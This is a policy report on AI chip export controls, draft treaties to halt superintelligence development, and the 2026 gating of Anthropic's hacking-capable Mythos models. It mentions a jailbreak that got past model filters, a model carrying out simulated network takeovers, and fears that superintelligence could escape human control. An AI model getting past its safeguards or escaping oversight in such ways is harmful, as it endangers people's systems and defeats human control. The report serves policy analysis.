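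The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, some 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them, and a few experiments would have to wait. The US National Institutes of Health turned the agreement into rules for its grant holders in June 1976 and began to loosen them within a few years, as experiments did not reveal the feared hazards. By 1982, patients could buy human insulin made by altered bacteria.

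Participants drew opposite lessons from the pause. Berg thought it had earned scientists the public's trust and allowed the research to flourish. Watson came to regret signing the letter, because he thought the scientists had frightened the public about dangers for which they had no evidence. In 1976, for instance, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of Harvard's planned experiments for several months. The harmless outcome doesn't settle the dispute, since the precautions may have been unnecessary or may have prevented accidents. The meeting was also narrower in scope than its reputation suggests. The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended, but their government was then setting up Biopreparat, which went on to use the new techniques on pathogens.

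The 1974 pause worked partly because it was brief and led to a way of doing the experiments safely. The scientists who warned about mirror life don't believe that containment could make it safe, so they are asking for restraint with no expected end. That is much harder to sustain, and whether it lasts will depend on who enters the field. Berg, looking back in *Nature* in 2008, wrote that scientists should agree on rules with the public as early as possible, because it would be too late once corporate researchers dominated a field. Companies may well want a mirror ribosome, even though they have little reason to want a mirror bacterium.

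## AI chips: export controls and proposals for an international halt

Scientists could agree to leave mirror bacteria alone because nobody makes money from them. Governments restrict AI chips even though they are among the most profitable products in the world. The United States has limited which chips its companies may sell to China since October 2022, and several groups now want to use the same hardware to stop anyone from building an AI much smarter than people.

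### Why chips come closest to a chokepoint

An AI model is a huge set of numbers, and training adjusts them until the model performs well. Developers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. Training methods can spread as easily as an encryption program, but training a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, takes thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months. The usual standard of comparison for these chips is Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, which can do about 10^15 operations a second.

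Few companies can make such chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). Two or three firms make most of the specialized memory that AI chips need. Inspectors who watched these companies would know about nearly every new AI chip, except the ones China makes for itself.

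Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide. With cooling and networking, 100,000 H100s draw roughly 140 megawatts, as much as 100,000 American homes. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre a tenth of that size. They are unsure whether agencies could find one with 1,000 chips, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

### A national lead or a halt for everyone

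The US government restricts chip exports mainly to stay ahead of China. The October 2022 rules targeted China's military modernisation, according to *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (Mondaq, 2023). Senator Tim Scott opened a hearing in December 2026 by saying that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

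Others want to control chips because they fear superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and his co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit, think developers don't know how to keep such an AI under control and that it could plausibly cause human extinction. If they are right, an American superintelligence would be as dangerous as a Chinese one, and keeping American companies ahead would not reduce the danger those companies create.

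The two aims also differ in how much evasion they can withstand. If the United States has millions of advanced chips and smugglers bring China 100,000, the United States keeps its lead. But a single hidden project might be enough to defeat a halt by building the AI that everyone else has agreed not to build.

A country that leads in AI could improve safety by using its lead to slow down and test its models, but the lead may be too short for that. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

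### Four years of changing rules

The first rules covered chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with one another. Nvidia responded by designing the H800, an H100 with slower connections, for Chinese customers. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 2,000 H800s to train its V3 model, which came close to the best American models of 2024. In October 2023 the Commerce Department stopped judging chips by their connections and began using performance density, the processing power per unit of chip area, which ruled out the H800. It also extended the licensing rules to 43 countries, because companies had been sending chips to China through third countries.

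In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a much broader rule. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes its worldwide licensing requirement, exemptions for close allies, and cap on sales to many other countries. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May. In August it announced that Nvidia and its American rival AMD could sell some chips in China if the government got 15% of the revenue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). In December it agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory.

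By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that none had shipped by then. Nvidia told investors in August that the Chinese government was restricting the sales, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026). Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China. For part of 2026, Beijing was doing more than Washington to keep the chips out, presumably because it wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips.

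### Renting what you can't buy

A company in Shanghai can train a model on chips in Malaysia without moving any hardware across a border. In ChinaTalk's January 2025 discussion *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the analyst Dylan Patel said that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, was a top customer of several American cloud companies. He also said that Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

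The Commerce Department had earlier advised that selling computing capacity as a service didn't count as an export. On 16 November 2026 it issued a rule restricting the practice. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule requires exporters to get a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 750 H100s. The rule also covers companies from other countries under American arms embargoes and can apply to chips that a foreign data centre has already installed.

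Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States. Exporters must ask data centres who their customers are. If a data centre refuses to answer, the government will presume that the exporter knew of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

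The Commerce Department may not have the power to restrict remote access to AI chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had supported a bill to expand its authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed more. The department now claims that renting chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats this claim with some amusement, since Chinese companies had been renting chips openly.

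Congress may settle the matter. At the start of December, lawmakers were trying to add parts of four chip bills to the annual defence bill. One of them, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions, but that doesn't guarantee passage. A year earlier, Congress planned to drop limits on chip sales from the previous defence bill, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025).

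### Smuggling, and what the controls achieved

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. The best-known estimate, in Grunewald and Fist's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a Center for a New American Security report, is that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand reached China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Smuggling may therefore have supplied China with a number of chips comparable to Huawei's output.

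The most prominent case concerns Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer. American authorities are investigating whether it helped smuggle restricted chips to China, which it denies. According to New York Times reporting summarised by Lau and colleagues, Commerce Department agents worked on the case for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department did not put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026. By then there was a scandal over an affair between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. China denies the allegation, and nobody has proved it publicly.

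According to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators*, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told senators on 3 December that he believed smugglers were bringing computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to customers it believed were diverting them. In KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026), he says that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that Nvidia has begun requiring customers to use software that tracks chips. Tracking should help, but the controls still depend heavily on a seller that earns the same amount whether a chip stays with its buyer or ends up in China.

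Huang has also claimed that the restrictions haven't slowed Chinese AI. He has a financial interest in saying so, and Chinese companies have behaved as if chips were scarce. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Companies would hardly pay smugglers or rent computers abroad if they could easily get what they needed at home. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, but no one knows how much shorter the gap would have been without export controls.

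In four years, export controls have made computing power scarcer in China but have not kept it out. That may be enough to preserve a lead in AI, but enforcing an international halt would require far stricter controls.

### A treaty run by two governments

The MIRI team's draft treaty, published in November 2025, would ban the development of superintelligence everywhere until researchers know how to make it safe, potentially for decades. It sets four limits:

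| Limit | What it applies to | Consequence of exceeding it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Training any model | Inspectors must approve and monitor the work |
| 10^23 FLOP | Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Banned |
| 10^24 FLOP | Training a new model | Banned |
| 16 H100s, or chips of equal power | Any connected group of chips | The chips must be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit |

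The limits on chips and on training fit together. An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 operations a second in the low-precision arithmetic that suits AI, and in practice developers might get half of that. Sixteen of them would therefore take

10^24 / (16 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.5) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds

or about two years, to reach the banned level. They would pass the monitoring limit in a week, but hardly anyone could do forbidden training with a cluster small enough to go unmonitored. By contrast, the 750 H100s that a Chinese company may rent without triggering the American rule would reach 10^24 FLOP in a little over two weeks.

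The ban would be strict. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the limit. People could keep using existing models, and applications such as medical AI and self-driving cars would be exempt.

The United States and China would initially be the only members of the treaty's Executive Council, each with a veto. Other countries could join the treaty but would have no vote on the council unless its members admitted them. Any training run above 10^22 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. A technical body would register chips, track new ones from the factory, and interview researchers who had worked on forbidden topics. Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster of more than 16 chips and move it into a declared facility.

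The draft treaty would rely on spies, satellites, power records and whistleblowers to catch cheats, and would give the whistleblowers asylum. Governments could also ask for surprise inspections of suspicious sites, with access within 24 hours. But the council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, so either the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which inspired this part of the draft, a surprise inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it, but no member has ever asked for one.

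The draft's alarming answer to a veto is to let members use cyberattacks or military strikes to stop a dangerous project if other measures fail, even in a country that never signed. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, compared with three for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters. If other countries were willing to enforce it, this rule would prevent a country from withdrawing with its capabilities intact, as North Korea did. Scher and colleagues admit that governments don't yet have the political will for any of this.

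### Sabotage instead of a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, rejects a voluntary pause, arguing that armies want the very capabilities that would trigger it and that nobody could verify it. The paper also rejects an American race for a monopoly. It argues that China could see the giant data centre required by satellite and would attack it rather than accept permanent inferiority.

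"Superintelligence Strategy," a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A country would be discouraged from making a bid for AI dominance because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The paper also calls for the great powers to keep AI chips away from terrorists and rogue states, as they do with uranium.

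This arrangement needs no central authority, so it avoids the problem of who would oversee one. But each great power would rely on its own intelligence services to decide when a rival had gone too far, which makes mistakes more likely. A government can detect a missile launch within minutes, but a software breakthrough may leave no trace outside the building, so the government might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Attacking a data centre in China or the United States could also start a war between nuclear powers, a risk that neither Israel nor the United States faced when bombing Iran.

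Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call treaties without verification "toothless". Scher and colleagues agree that verification is essential, but think chips make it possible. Both proposals ultimately depend on the threat of force, so the main disagreement is over whether inspectors could reduce how often force is needed.

### A weekly permission to run

Vitalik Buterin, who mainly favours building defences, suggests a milder scheme in *d/acc* (2025). Each industrial AI chip would contain a secure component that lets it run only if it receives a digital signature every week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties. In an emergency, the bodies could withhold their signatures and cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Buterin would turn to this only if he became convinced that making companies legally liable for harm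 was not enough.

The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so the three bodies could not shut down one country's chips and leave their allies' running, and it would be hard to exempt an army. Buterin contrasts this with export controls, which depend on trusting one's own side and not the other. Inspectors would check a random sample of chips for tampering, and consumer devices would be exempt.

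Since all three signatures are necessary, any one body could stop nearly all the world's AI computing by refusing to sign. A government that captured one of the bodies could threaten to do this, though it would shut down its own chips along with everyone else's. A shutdown would do so much damage that the bodies might hesitate to withhold their signatures even in a real emergency.

The hardware isn't ready either. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure controls of this kind would take two to five years to develop, and they think adapting existing chips would take another year or two. Chinese manufacturers would also have to build the component into their own chips.

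### How cheaper training weakens a fixed limit

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, a nearly threefold fall each year. The uncertainty range of five to 14 months corresponds to a yearly fall of between about fivefold and 1.8-fold. In January 2025, Dario Amodei guessed that the yearly fall was fourfold.

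Suppose the treaty fixes its limit at 10^24 FLOP and leaves it there. The table shows how much computing it would have taken in the first year to match a model trained at the limit in later years:

| Yearly fall in computing needed | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 2 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^25 |
| 3-fold | 3 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 |
| 5-fold | 5 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^27 |

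Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. At the middle rate, a developer could therefore surpass GPT-4 within three years without breaking the rule. After five years, the limit would allow the equivalent of more than 200 times the computing it allowed at the start.

Governments could lower the limits to keep up, but inspectors would soon have to monitor people's home computers. At a threefold yearly rate, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five H100s after one year, two after two years, and a fifth of an H100 after four, which is close to a top gaming card. Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring could work and consider it morally undesirable.

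Their solution is to ban research that makes training cheaper. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom only hundreds are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and a single idea can greatly reduce the computing needed. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven. Governments would again be trying to contain knowledge. Existing AI models might also help with forbidden research. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that models weren't obviously capable enough for this to matter much, but models have improved considerably since then.

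Buterin accepts that any hardware pause is temporary, because he expects that whatever a supercomputer can do will be possible on a laptop five years later. This looks too pessimistic for training. If the computing needed falls by two-thirds each year, a job that takes 10,000 H100s now would still take about 41 after five years. Even so, chip limits alone can only delay the danger.

### Is uranium the right comparison?

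Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn, a defence researcher, argue in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology and that no AI input is as easy to withhold as uranium. They also think AI's strategic value rises gradually, whereas a country either has a nuclear bomb or doesn't.

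| | Enriched uranium | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | A small industry that inspectors already watch | Companies, universities and governments almost everywhere |
| Peaceful uses | Mainly reactor fuel, rarely at bomb grade | Nearly everything that uses AI |
| Amount needed for something dangerous | About 25 kg of uranium-235, which hardly changes | Unknown, and falling every year |
| Use from a distance | Impossible | Easy, by renting |
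| Useful life | Practically unlimited | A few years |

Most of the differences favour Horowitz and Kahn, but the last one doesn't. A country can keep hidden uranium for decades, but hidden chips will be outdated in a few years, unless better methods make up for the older hardware.

Their strongest evidence is that smugglers have got advanced chips into China despite tight control of the supply chain. But the export controls never included a register of every chip or inspectors in data centres, so their failures don't prove that a treaty with both would fail. The treaty would still have to work far better than the controls have. If the 140,000 chips that may have reached China in 2024 were all as fast as an H100 and someone put them in one data centre, they could exceed the treaty's training limit in about two hours.

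The argument about gradual value applies better to today's AI than to superintelligence. Horowitz and Kahn concede that a breakthrough might give its creator a lasting advantage, though they call the idea unproven. The comparison with a bomb is much closer for anyone who thinks superintelligence is possible and deadly. Nuclear policy also involves more than controlling uranium. FIIA's *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* argues that the history of the arms race still offers useful lessons, including that unrestrained competition spreads unsafe technology.

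### Rival chips and ordinary users

Horowitz and Kahn also expect the leading chip companies to lose their dominance, because export controls give China a reason to build replacements. Investors seem to agree. Shares in Moore Threads, a Chinese chip designer, rose about 500% on their first day of trading in December 2025. Huang argues that selling chips to China would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. China's replacements are still limited, partly because ASML is not allowed to sell its most advanced chipmaking machines there.

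This is a serious objection to the export controls but a weaker one to the treaty, because China would be a member and would have to open its chip factories to inspection. The controls also encourage China to build a separate supply chain, which would make a later treaty harder to verify. If the chips are sold instead, inspectors might one day have to find all 880,000 that Washington approved.

The treaty would also deprive ordinary users of a lot. Inspectors could tell AI chips from phone chips fairly easily, so most of the electronics industry would carry on as before. But AI companies would have to stop making better general-purpose models, and nobody can say which medicines or inventions people would lose as a result. Scher and colleagues accept this loss because they think even a 10% chance of extinction is intolerable. People who consider the risk much smaller, or who expect AI to save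 many lives soon, could reasonably refuse to accept it.

### Who would control the controllers?

Scher and colleagues concede that a body that tracks chips and researchers could be used for authoritarian ends. They reply that the present course is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. This is a good argument if superintelligence can be controlled. But they want the treaty mainly because they think it probably can't be, and in that case those few people would have no such power to abuse.

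Neither Washington nor Beijing could change the treaty's rules alone, which protects each from abuse by the other but offers everyone else less protection from abuse by both. Each government's veto also makes the restrictions hard to end. If scientists learned to build superintelligence safely, both governments would have to agree to lift the ban, and either might refuse in order to keep its rival under inspection. A government that wanted to leave could do so only by giving up its large clusters, and it could still be attacked if it tried to build a superintelligence.

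## AI models withheld for their hacking ability

Chip controls limit who can train a powerful AI model. A company that has trained one can also limit who uses it by keeping the model on its own servers, which is called gated access. Customers send requests over the internet but never hold a copy, so the company can choose its customers, monitor their requests and cut them off. In 2026, one company gated access to a model that was unusually good at breaking into computers, and within three months the US government was helping to decide who could use such models.

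### A head start for defenders

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company believed the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic expected less careful developers to have similar models before long, and it wanted the people who maintain important software to fix the flaws in it first.

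Anthropic therefore gave the model to about 50 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, along with up to $100 million in usage credits. It warned of severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security, which is well short of a species-level risk. In June it added about 150 organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people, where "affect" covers anything from a stolen password to a hospital without power.

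Anthropic had a commercial interest in making its model sound formidable, but the British government's AI Security Institute also tested it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. Taking over the institute's simulated company network requires 32 steps, about 20 hours' work for a human expert. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

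The simulated network had no staff defending it, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the model. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it network access, but could not tell whether the model would succeed against good defences.

### How long the lead lasted

Anthropic had estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar abilities. On 30 April, 23 days after the announcement, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished the same simulated attack in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). With so few attempts, the difference between two successes and three means very little. In a later round of tests, Mythos Preview succeeded six times and GPT-5.5 three times, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber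 capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had managed before.

Anthropic's lead lasted about three weeks, or not much longer. But OpenAI put filters on the public versions of its models and offered less restricted ones only to security professionals it had vetted. So even after Anthropic's lead ended, a criminal without that approval still had to get past the filters, steal access or wait for somebody to publish a comparable model. That barrier now depended on the customer checks and filters of two companies instead of one.

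### Finding is faster than fixing

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (2026) does not give the total number of flaws the partners themselves fixed, so outsiders cannot tell how much safer the head start made their software.

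Better figures exist for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly at outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had flagged as serious and confirmed 91% as real, but only 62% as serious. By late May, Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

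In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained that almost nothing had been patched, that something about the data seemed "fishy", and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. Anthropic had already addressed part of this criticism, saying that it was early in the 90 days maintainers customarily get before a flaw becomes public, that some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and that publishing details of unpatched flaws would help attackers.

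The excuse about timing is weaker now. Anthropic's online tally (2026) shows that by 2 November it had reported 5,087 flaws of all grades in open-source projects, and maintainers had patched 629 that it knew of, or 12%. Those patches protect only the people who install them. Even if maintainers had made all the repairs since April, they would need about four more years to clear the rest at the same pace. That estimate is too pessimistic, because many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic had sent more than 3,000 without an outside check, so some will be false alarms. Still, the tally suggests that defenders lacked people to make repairs more than they lacked time with the model.

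Companies can fix their own code much faster. In three weeks, customers of a new Anthropic security product patched over 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale. Those flaws may have been easier ones, but defenders could still do a lot of useful work without the restricted model.

### A voluntary review

Within weeks, the White House had urged Anthropic not to give more organisations access to Mythos Preview, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in late April. President Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI and security in May, but called off the ceremony at the last minute after several technology executives objected. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) quotes him as saying, "I didn’t like certain aspects of it." Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* attributes the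 delay to worries about American competitiveness, and notes that the final version cut the government's review from 90 days to 30.

On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In it, the administration argues that advanced AI makes the country stronger but raises new national security questions, which agencies should address with industry and without "overly burdensome regulation".

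Under the order, the director of the NSA uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. This section of the order cannot be used to create a compulsory licence.

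The order sets no date for public release, though many press reports described it as requiring a 30-day review beforehand. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that a developer and the government could keep a model among trusted partners indefinitely. The 30-day review also comes before those partners can start looking for flaws. Since OpenAI needed only about three weeks to come close to Anthropic, a full review could use up most of the head start that gating is supposed to provide.

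### The June directive

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with filters. If a request seemed to involve hacking or dangerous biology, for instance, an older model answered it instead. Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions, remained available only to selected users.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement applied wherever the person lived and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no quick way to exclude only foreigners, so it disabled both models for every customer that day. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented.

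The administration said it had acted because Amazon had warned of a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards, and Anthropic had failed to take the warning seriously. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputes that the jailbreak was dangerous. As the company understood it, a user asked the model to read some code and fix any flaws, and the model found a few minor ones that were already known. Anthropic later reported that in one case the model had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, but that every other model the company tested could do the same, including much weaker ones.

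That comes from Anthropic's own testing, and the company wanted its product back on sale. But the example shows how hard it is to filter a dual-use skill, since the Glasswing partners used the same skill every day to find and fix flaws in code. Anthropic says no developer can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, so a rule that withdrew a model whenever anyone found a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly every release.

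Nationality was also a poor guide to the danger. If the jailbreak could help a foreign hacker, it could help an American one just as much. The letter still left Americans free to use the model, because the government had used an export law, and export laws apply to foreigners.

It isn't clear that the law applied even to them. The letter relied partly on a regulation about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered foreign nationals from every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it is a considerable stretch to say Anthropic has exported the model at all, because a person who uses Fable receives an answer and never sees the model's parameters or code. The Commerce Department's older guidance on rented computing power supports this view. The government could reply that a rival can copy some of a model's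 ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. On 23 June one customer, Legion Legaltech, sued.

By then officials were negotiating with Anthropic, and access returned in stages:

| Dates in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Open to the public | Selected users |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Organisations on a government list, including their foreign employees |
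| From 1 July | Open to the public again | Users chosen by Anthropic, with no export licence required |

In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick said Anthropic had made significant progress and suitable safeguards were in place. He reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter with the government's help. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that in over 99% of cases it blocks the technique Amazon found.

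Officials never published a standard that Anthropic had failed or later met. The office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) released a letter dated 18 June asking Commerce what criteria it would use to restore access and who would decide. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and were not legally required to (S&P Global, 2026).

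### From an order to requests

OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to everyone on 26 June, but that day it released the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the government had asked for the limited release. OpenAI complained that reviews of this kind were not sustainable. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

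In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the executive order called for, but declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the word "voluntary" no longer means much. A company that has just watched the government shut down a competitor's best model will probably agree to a request. The Center is a liberal think tank and a frequent critic of Trump, but Altman's reluctance supports its argument.

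The companies meanwhile moved towards restricting particular functions instead of whole models. In September OpenAI put its new model, GPT-6 Astra, in the highest category of cyber risk under its safety rules. It then released a version that refuses advanced hacking requests, and kept the full cyber functions for a small group of testers. On 6 October Anthropic opened three levels of access for security professionals, each with looser filters than ordinary customers get, and moved the Glasswing partners into one of them. Ordinary users lose much less this way than if the model were withheld, but the filters have to work, because anyone who gets past them can use the underlying ability.

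On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business) signed a voluntary accord on how the companies supervise themselves. CNA (2026) reports that they met officials on 3 December to set dates. Each company agreed that by the end of the year it would form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards in place, and it will aim to have had an independent board committee review its compliance. The auditors might catch a company that breaks its promises, although each company hires its own. None of these measures would check a government decision about who may use a model.

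The White House statement on that meeting also mentioned cryptography. Officials and the companies repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". CNA's report doesn't identify the discoveries or say whether the companies withheld them. The assessment is hard to judge without knowing what kind of discovery it covers. A patch can fix a mistake in one encryption program, but a weakness in a widely used method would force everyone to replace the method, which can take years.

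In the spring, Anthropic had dealt with a fixable flaw that Mythos Preview found in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. The flaw let an attacker forge security certificates and so set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. Anthropic withheld its full analysis until after the patch. Nothing links that flaw to the December statement, but it is a good example of when to withhold a discovery, because the secrecy had a clear purpose and could end once the flaw was patched.

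### The case for gating

Gating gives defenders what Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls an adaptation buffer, which is time to prepare before everyone has a capability. Mozilla's 271 repairs are evidence that some defenders used it well. Even a short buffer can be useful, since maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview once they got to it.

A developer can also reverse a gated release, which nobody can do with a published model. Anthropic complied with the June directive the same day by cutting off a model that it said had reached hundreds of millions of people. The company also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, which helps to catch misuse but reduces customers' privacy.

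Restricting access to these models shuts out most defenders along with the attackers. Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations will probably need the best cyber tools, but even after the June expansion it had only about 200 partners, less than 0.2% of that number. The partners maintain software that many others depend on, so they protect far more people than you would expect from so few organisations, but a small hospital without access still can't use the model to check its own network.

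The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of this kind, but argues that restricting access is a poor long-term policy because other developers, including those who publish their models, will soon catch up. It also warns that restrictions may divert money and attention from repairing software, and notes that the administration proposed to cut $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget. That cut looks unwise, but restricting access didn't cause it. Keeping a model on a private server costs the government little, and Project Glasswing itself paid for repairs.

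### Who decides, and by what rules

The critics' argument about power is stronger. Some secrecy is reasonable, because if the NSA published its test, developers could train their models to score just below the threshold, and attackers might learn which skills worried the agency. But this doesn't explain why the public can't see who makes the decision, how long it may take or how a company can appeal.

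Secret rules also make favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of the government naming the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. There's no evidence that anything like this has happened. Just Security is more concerned that large AI companies might welcome a system that lets them help write the rules and shuts out smaller competitors. The law firm A&O Shearman advised companies to approach the agencies early and position themselves to become trusted partners.

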